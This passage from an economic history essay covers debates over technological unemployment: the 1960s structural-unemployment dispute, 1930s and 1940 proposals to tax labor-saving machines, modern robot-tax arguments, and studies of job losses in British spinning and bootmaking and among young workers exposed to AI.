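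Data on job vacancies might have settled the argument more directly, because more unfilled jobs at the same unemployment rate would mean that workers and jobs matched less well than before. The United States collected no national vacancy figures, so Solow used an index of help-wanted advertisements in newspapers in 33 cities. He saw no clear increase in advertising at a given level of unemployment, but he called the index a "very unsatisfactory source of knowledge."

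Eleanor Gilpatrick of the University of Illinois, who also wrote a book on the dispute, *Structural unemployment and aggregate demand* (1966), thought that even a complete count of vacancies could mislead. In her contribution to the comments by Killingsworth and colleagues, she argued that economists must match vacancies to the unemployed by occupation and place. A shortage of one skill can also prevent other jobs from appearing. Suppose a firm needs one programmer and five clerks to open an office and cannot find a programmer. It advertises one job, while five clerks who could have worked there stay unemployed. Unemployed people then outnumber vacancies, which looks like weak demand even though the cause is a skill shortage.

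### The tax cut of 1964

Congress passed the tax cut early in 1964, when unemployment was 5.4 percent. At first neither side looked entirely right. By early 1965 the rate was 4.8 percent, and Gardner Ackley, Heller's successor, conceded that the cut would not bring unemployment down to 4 percent on its own. Killingsworth thought the economy had reached the bottleneck he had predicted, and that further tax cuts could not reduce unemployment significantly. Unemployment then fell faster, and the official annual average went from 5.7 percent in 1963 to 5.2 in 1964, 4.5 in 1965 and 3.8 in 1966.

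Public alarm about automation had meanwhile led Congress to establish a national commission in 1964, with Solow among its members. A U.S. Senate subcommittee took testimony that July on bills to create such a commission. The commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, appeared in February 1966 and blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade mainly on slow growth in demand. It described the unemployed as standing in a line, with the least educated at the back. In this account, demand determines how far down the line employers hire, while technology and schooling affect each person's place in it.

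The commission saw limits to what spending could do and recommended that the government create public service jobs for people whom employers passed over even in good times. Garth Mangum, its executive secretary, had suggested to Congress in 1965 that there might be nearly two million such people, roughly the number who had been out of work for more than half of 1963.

Many economists thought the fall in unemployment proved the structural explanation wrong. Killingsworth replied in 1979 that they had credited the tax cut with everything that happened after it. Unemployment fell by 2.1 percentage points between early 1964 and its low of 3.3 percent in 1969. He attributed 0.9 points of this to the Vietnam War, because the draft took young men out of the civilian labor force and led others to enroll in college. He attributed another 0.5 points to government job and training programs, which expanded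 just as officials began to count their participants as employed, and 0.2 points to a change in definitions in 1967. Without these effects, which total 1.6 points, unemployment would have fallen only to about 4.9 percent, close to his original prediction.

This reply shows that the official figures exaggerate what the tax cut did, but it does not establish that unemployment was structural. If a draftee leaves a job and an unemployed person takes it, that person was employable. The draft lowers unemployment without such hiring only if the draftee would otherwise have been unemployed. War spending is also a problem for the structural explanation, because it adds to demand. Its effect on unemployment counts against Heller's claim that a tax cut would be enough, but it supports his view that people were out of work because spending was too low.

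Killingsworth's best evidence on this point is that about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968 were in defense industries, so the kind of spending may have mattered as well as the amount. Solow had argued earlier that the kind matters less than it seems. He estimated that each dollar of government purchases leads to about another dollar of income as people spend their earnings, which go to ordinary goods whatever the government bought.

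Killingsworth's estimates are also for 1969, so they do not show how much of the fall in unemployment by 1966 was due to the war. The evidence least affected by the war comes from before the large American buildup in Vietnam began in the summer of 1965. *The Problem of Unemployment* (1966), a lecture from November 1965, reports that unemployment was still nearly 4.5 percent in the latest survey then available. That is below the 4.8 percent at which Killingsworth thought tax cuts had reached their limit, but not far enough below 5 percent to refute his original prediction.

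Denmark offers a better test, because it had no war boom. Solow reports that Danish officials had also begun in the 1950s to call their unemployment structural. Demand grew quickly after 1957, before most of the government's training and regional programs had begun to operate. Between the spring of 1957 and the autumn of 1962, overall unemployment fell from 7.8 to 1.5 percent, and unemployment among unskilled workers fell from 13.5 to 2.6 percent. Comparing spring with autumn slightly exaggerates the drop, but workers who had seemed unemployable clearly found jobs when employers needed them. Denmark was a much smaller country, so this does not show how low American unemployment could have gone.

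### How economists settled the two disputes

The verdict against Killingsworth did not last. In July 1978 the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers said that unemployment increasingly required policies for specific structural problems. The unemployment rate was then 5.7 percent, close to the 5.6 percent when Heller promised that a tax cut would be enough. Killingsworth says that events changed economists' minds more than arguments did, since unemployment had risen again as the war wound down.

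Woirol uses the two debates to study how economists reach a consensus, and his 1996 book covers the techniques they use to establish one, according to the publisher's description. The first debate faded after the Second World War brought full employment, although its questions about displaced workers were still open. The 1960s debate ended in much the same way, with economists declaring it over when unemployment fell during another war, although Killingsworth and his critics still disagreed about what the figures on education and occupation meant.

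## The movement to tax machines, and how Woirol's work is used now

While economists in the 1930s argued over whether machines caused lasting unemployment, many other Americans were sure of it and wanted a tax on the machines. Schneider found an earlier proposal, possibly the first, in a 1780 booklet that called for taxing spinning machines because they were replacing workers. In *The Machine Taxers*, Woirol (2018) follows the American movement, which was loosely organized but had supporters across the country. It began in conversations among friends and letters to local newspapers and eventually produced proposals for federal policy, but professional economists did not support it.

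### A plan from Portland, Oregon

Philip Ickler of Portland, Oregon, testified at the 1935 Senate committee hearings on the bill that became the Social Security Act. He told the senators that he represented only himself, but also that millions of working men were behind his plan. His testimony and the pamphlet he submitted appear in the hearing record after the *Statement of Nathan Cronheim*.

Ickler thought the bill did too little. It offered pensions of about $30 a month from age 65, but he wanted $50 for a married man from age 60. He also wanted unemployment insurance for about five million people, averaging $12.50 a week, which comes to about $3.25 billion a year. To pay for both, he proposed that each employee contribute a dollar a week and that the owners of labor-saving machines pay a tax based on what each machine had cost.

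| Price of the machine when new | First charge | Each of the next two years | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100 | $1 per $100 | 50 cents | 25 cents a year |
| $50 to $100 | $1 | 50 cents | 25 cents a year |
| $25 to $50 | 75 cents | 35 cents | 25 cents a year |
| $10 to $25 | 50 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents for one more year |

Ickler compared his tax to the license and gasoline taxes that had paid for the highways. He reasoned that if motorists paid for the roads their cars needed, the owners of other machines could pay for the unemployment those machines caused. He also thought the tax would be hard to evade, because almost every machine had a serial number. He did not want to get rid of machines, and his rates would hardly have discouraged anyone from buying one. The owner of a $1,000 machine would have paid $10 in the first year, while a single worker's contributions came to $52.

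The plan had serious gaps. Ickler did not say whether the later charges on expensive machines were also per $100, so the second-year tax on the $1,000 machine could be $5 or 50 cents. He listed the same tax under both unemployment insurance and pensions without explaining whether owners would pay it twice. He told the senators that the rate should depend on how many workers a machine displaced, but his schedule depended only on price, so the tax on a press that allowed a town to start its first newspaper would be the same as on an identical press that put printers out of work.

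His revenue estimate was also far too high. He expected $2.5 billion a year from an average tax of $5 per machine, which implies 500 million machines, or about four for every American. At his rates, an average tax of $5 requires an average price of about $500, even if every machine is new. Together, the machines would have cost about $250 billion, more than three times the value of everything the United States produced in 1935.

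### The O'Mahoney bill

In 1940 Joseph O'Mahoney, a Democratic senator from Wyoming, sponsored a more sophisticated version. He wanted "to balance men and machines," according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Men and Machines* (1940), a New Zealand newspaper item based on comment in the *Christian Science Monitor*. His "labor differential tax" would apply to a company's gross income minus its spending on wages and materials. Employers would pay more if they used more machinery than average and benefit if they used more labor than average. The newspaper did not report a rate.

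Suppose two furniture makers each sell $100,000 worth of chairs and spend $40,000 on wood. The first works mostly by hand and pays $50,000 in wages, so it owes tax on $10,000. The second has machines and pays only $20,000 in wages, so it owes tax on $40,000. Taxing what remains after wood and wages avoids Ickler's problem of deciding which machines to count, but that amount also includes rent, interest and profit. A company with few machines and a large profit could owe as much as a heavily mechanized one.

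The columnist William Bruckart, in *Bruckart's Washington Digest*, joked that he might have to pay tax on his old typewriter. He admitted he was exaggerating, but he called it a "superhuman task" to classify machinery as labor-saving or not. That objection applies better to Ickler's plan than to the tax the *Monitor* described, which officials could calculate from a company's accounts. Bruckart also reported that Senator George Norris of Nebraska feared the bill would put up a "stop sign" against progress by leaving people little reason to invent anything.

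O'Mahoney saw his bill as help for private business. He argued that the government had shown it could not provide enough jobs, so it should reward companies that hired more people. Bruckart accepted the premise but saw no chance that Congress would pass the bill. The *Monitor* replied that, in the long run, labor-saving methods had created more jobs than they removed, and that manufacturers already paid property tax on their machines. It also said that the new payroll taxes for social security might be discouraging employers from hiring, and suggested that Congress reconsider them.

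### Why economists stayed away and the idea faded

Economists' theories in those years gave them little reason to support a machine tax. Those who relied on compensation theory expected cheaper goods to create new jobs, and the tax would make goods more expensive. Those who blamed unemployment on rigid wages wanted wages to adjust. Ickler conceded part of the economists' likely case when he told the senators that the consumer always pays in the end.

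Some economists did want employers to bear part of the cost of displacement. Küsters and Schneider describe Sumner Slichter's proposal for a "dismissal wage," a fee a company would pay when it laid off a worker because of new technology. Other economists of the 1930s argued that without such a payment, companies would ignore the social cost of adopting machines. A dismissal wage is better targeted than a machine tax, because a company that buys a machine and lays nobody off owes nothing. But it doesn't help people the company would have hired if it had not bought the machine.

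Organized labor did not call for a machine tax in the hearings published as *Unemployment in the United States*. William Green, the president of the American Federation of Labor, told Congress that labor did not oppose mechanical devices. He asked for a share of the benefits and for help for the people who paid "the greatest price." When a congressman suggested delaying new machines until the workers they displaced could find other jobs, Green answered that labor had not asked for that.

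Woirol finds that the machine tax proposals faded rapidly after 1940, and he connects this with three things, one of which was the rise of Keynesian analysis. Keynesians called for the government to fight unemployment by spending more or cutting taxes, as it did in 1964. A machine tax has no obvious place in such a policy, though Keynesian theory does not rule out every version. Ickler wanted to pay out the revenue as pensions and benefits, most of which the recipients would presumably have spent. A Keynesian could still object that funding these payments by borrowing would add more to total spending than funding them by taxing businesses.

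Critics, including Norris, also kept accusing the machine taxers of opposing progress. The charge was unfair in Ickler's case, but the coming of war probably made it more damaging. Econlib quotes the historian Amy Sue Bix on how international events had changed Americans' attitudes by 1940, when labor-saving machines that had looked like a threat in the Depression came to look like a virtue. War production soon provided jobs, which removed the main reason for the tax.

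Third, Woirol notes that the machine taxers gave few details about how their policy would work. Ickler offered more detail than most people who write to a newspaper, including a full schedule of rates, but he did not specify what the tax covered or how often owners would pay it.

### Robot taxes

Woirol is not surprised that the idea of taxing machines returns. Voters are used to a government that manages the economy, and they know it can use taxes to do so. When they worry about displacement, a tax on machines is an obvious suggestion. He writes that the American economy of the 2010s met these conditions. He has made no known public statement about AI.

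The best-known proposal of the 2010s came from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors faster innovation, quotes him as saying that governments should be willing to raise taxes and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat." Gates went further than Ickler, who wanted only the revenue. A tax high enough to slow adoption also raises less money than it would if companies kept buying as many machines.

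According to ITIF, supporters of a robot tax make three main arguments. They say that government revenue will fall if few people work, and that inequality will grow as less of the national income goes to labor. They also say that the tax would make the economy more efficient, because governments already tax labor. This last argument does not depend on forecasts of mass unemployment. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $105 when a robot does it. If the employer must also pay $10 in payroll tax for the person, the robot is $5 cheaper, and the employer buys it even though it uses more resources. A tax of more than $5 on the robot would prevent this waste.

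The main economic case against the tax is that it discourages the investment workers need for their wages to rise. ITIF pointed out that American productivity had grown unusually slowly for more than a decade, while the large baby boom generation was beginning to retire. With more retirees to support, workers can take home much higher pay only if each produces more. ITIF wanted Congress to offer an investment tax credit for machinery and to make permanent a temporary rule on "first-year expensing," which lets a company deduct the cost of equipment in the year it buys it.

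This is a good argument against taxing a robot that does a $100 task for $60. The efficiency argument still holds for the $105 robot, which makes the economy poorer and which the company buys only because of the payroll tax. But Congress could correct that by reducing the payroll tax instead of taxing robots, which is roughly what the *Monitor* suggested in 1940. Nobody would then have to decide what counts as a robot, though the government would need to find the money for social security somewhere else.

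An older objection concerns trade. Jean-Baptiste Say, whose views Küsters and Schneider summarize, warned that a country that bans machines loses customers to places that use them, so its workers lose their jobs anyway. A modest tax would do less damage than a ban. The danger is greater for car factories, which compete with foreign producers, than for supermarkets, whose customers live nearby.

### How historians and economists use Woirol

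The 1996 book has mainly served specialists. The review in *Choice*, which Powell's reproduces, called it concise "though encyclopedic and well-documented" and recommended it for graduate and research collections. Küsters and Schneider use the book for dates and background. They found no article that used the term "technological unemployment" before the 1930s in the twelve journals they studied, which fits Woirol's account of when the debate among economists began. They think Slichter probably coined the term in the *New Republic* in February 1928, though writers often credit Keynes because he used it in a famous 1930 essay.

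Their survey also shows why the history is still useful to economists. They excluded 20 of their 153 articles, mostly because these were not original research or used the term only in a citation, and read the other 133 closely. They found that 85 gave no definition of technological unemployment, and the definitions in the rest were almost always a few words long. Ninety-seven articles accepted that technological unemployment was possible and only four denied it. Küsters and Schneider warn that this agreement may rest on a misunderstanding, because with so few clear definitions, the writers may have meant different things by the term.

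The survey is less informative about whether technological unemployment has actually happened. Only 36 articles stated or implied that it had, and 26 of those gave examples, most often the United States in the 1920s or 1930s. Economists therefore still draw on the period Woirol studied, although economists at the time could not settle the question. Students are unlikely to learn about technological unemployment from their textbooks. Küsters and Schneider examined 19 editions of Paul Samuelson's textbook and 43 other textbooks from the 2000s and 2010s, and found that they leave it out when they discuss how technology affects employment.

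*Inventing ourselves out of jobs?* (Bix, 2000) covers the people who appear only at the edges of Woirol's 1996 book. It has separate chapters on government, labor unions, popular culture, business, and scientists and engineers during the Depression, and continues into the postwar decades. Econlib's excerpts from the book describe residents who were furious at a road contractor for bringing in $75,000 worth of heavy machinery and finishing the job with eight men, when a comparable site nearby employed forty men with shovels. The excerpts also include Meredith Givens's estimate that mechanization accounted for at most 10 to 15 percent of joblessness. Givens blamed the rest on "idle machines rather than the busy machines."

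In "The Machine Taxers," Woirol turned to the kind of history Bix had written, studying members of the public whom economists had ignored. His 1996 book can explain why economists found a theory convincing, but explaining why a senator would sponsor a bill that economists did not support requires a history like Bix's.

### Did the machines cost jobs?

Two recent studies of Britain try to measure how many jobs machines destroyed in single industries, which neither historian set out to do. The studies reach very different results.

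In 2026 Schneider published a study of hand-spinning, the work of turning wool, cotton or flax into yarn at a spinning wheel. Around 1770 hand-spinning employed about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8 percent of the population, nearly all of them women. Spinning machines raised output per worker more than a hundredfold by 1830. Spinning factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

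Britain had no unemployment statistics in this period, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources that describe what work was available. The largest is a government survey of poor relief from 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 percent reported none. He also compared the same places at two dates. Around 1770 only one of them had little or irregular work for women, but by the 1830s half of them did, and none reported any spinning.

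This is strong evidence that the spinners' work disappeared and that many women found nothing adequate to replace it, but weaker evidence of how much unemployment the machines caused. Britain's population nearly doubled between the two dates, and some parishes might have run short of work for women even without the machines. But several parishes named the loss of spinning as a cause without being asked, which is hard to explain if population growth was the only cause.

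Hillary Vipond studied English bootmaking, which mechanized in the second half of the nineteenth century. She used more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to separate the tasks within the trade, in a paper that the economics blog Marginal Revolution presents in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. She found that 152,000 artisans' jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared, a net loss of 8,000. The old craft shrank because young men stopped entering it. Existing bootmakers rarely lost their work, because factories adopted the machines slowly and people kept buying boots.

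Slichter's dismissal wage would have raised very little money in Vipond's bootmaking industry, since employers dismissed so few people. Her result also shows what the surveys of the 1920s could miss. Lubin interviewed workers after factories had laid them off, a method that cannot detect young men who would have become bootmakers but never got the chance. The totals for bootmaking do not show whether these men found better jobs, worse jobs or none.

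Researchers studying AI and young workers now have a similar problem, and their 2026 results were mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees. According to a Head Topics report (2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This suggests that something else, such as weak demand, explains at least part of the Canadian decline. The French result resembles Vipond's, because employers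 can stop hiring young people for years before the change shows up in total employment.
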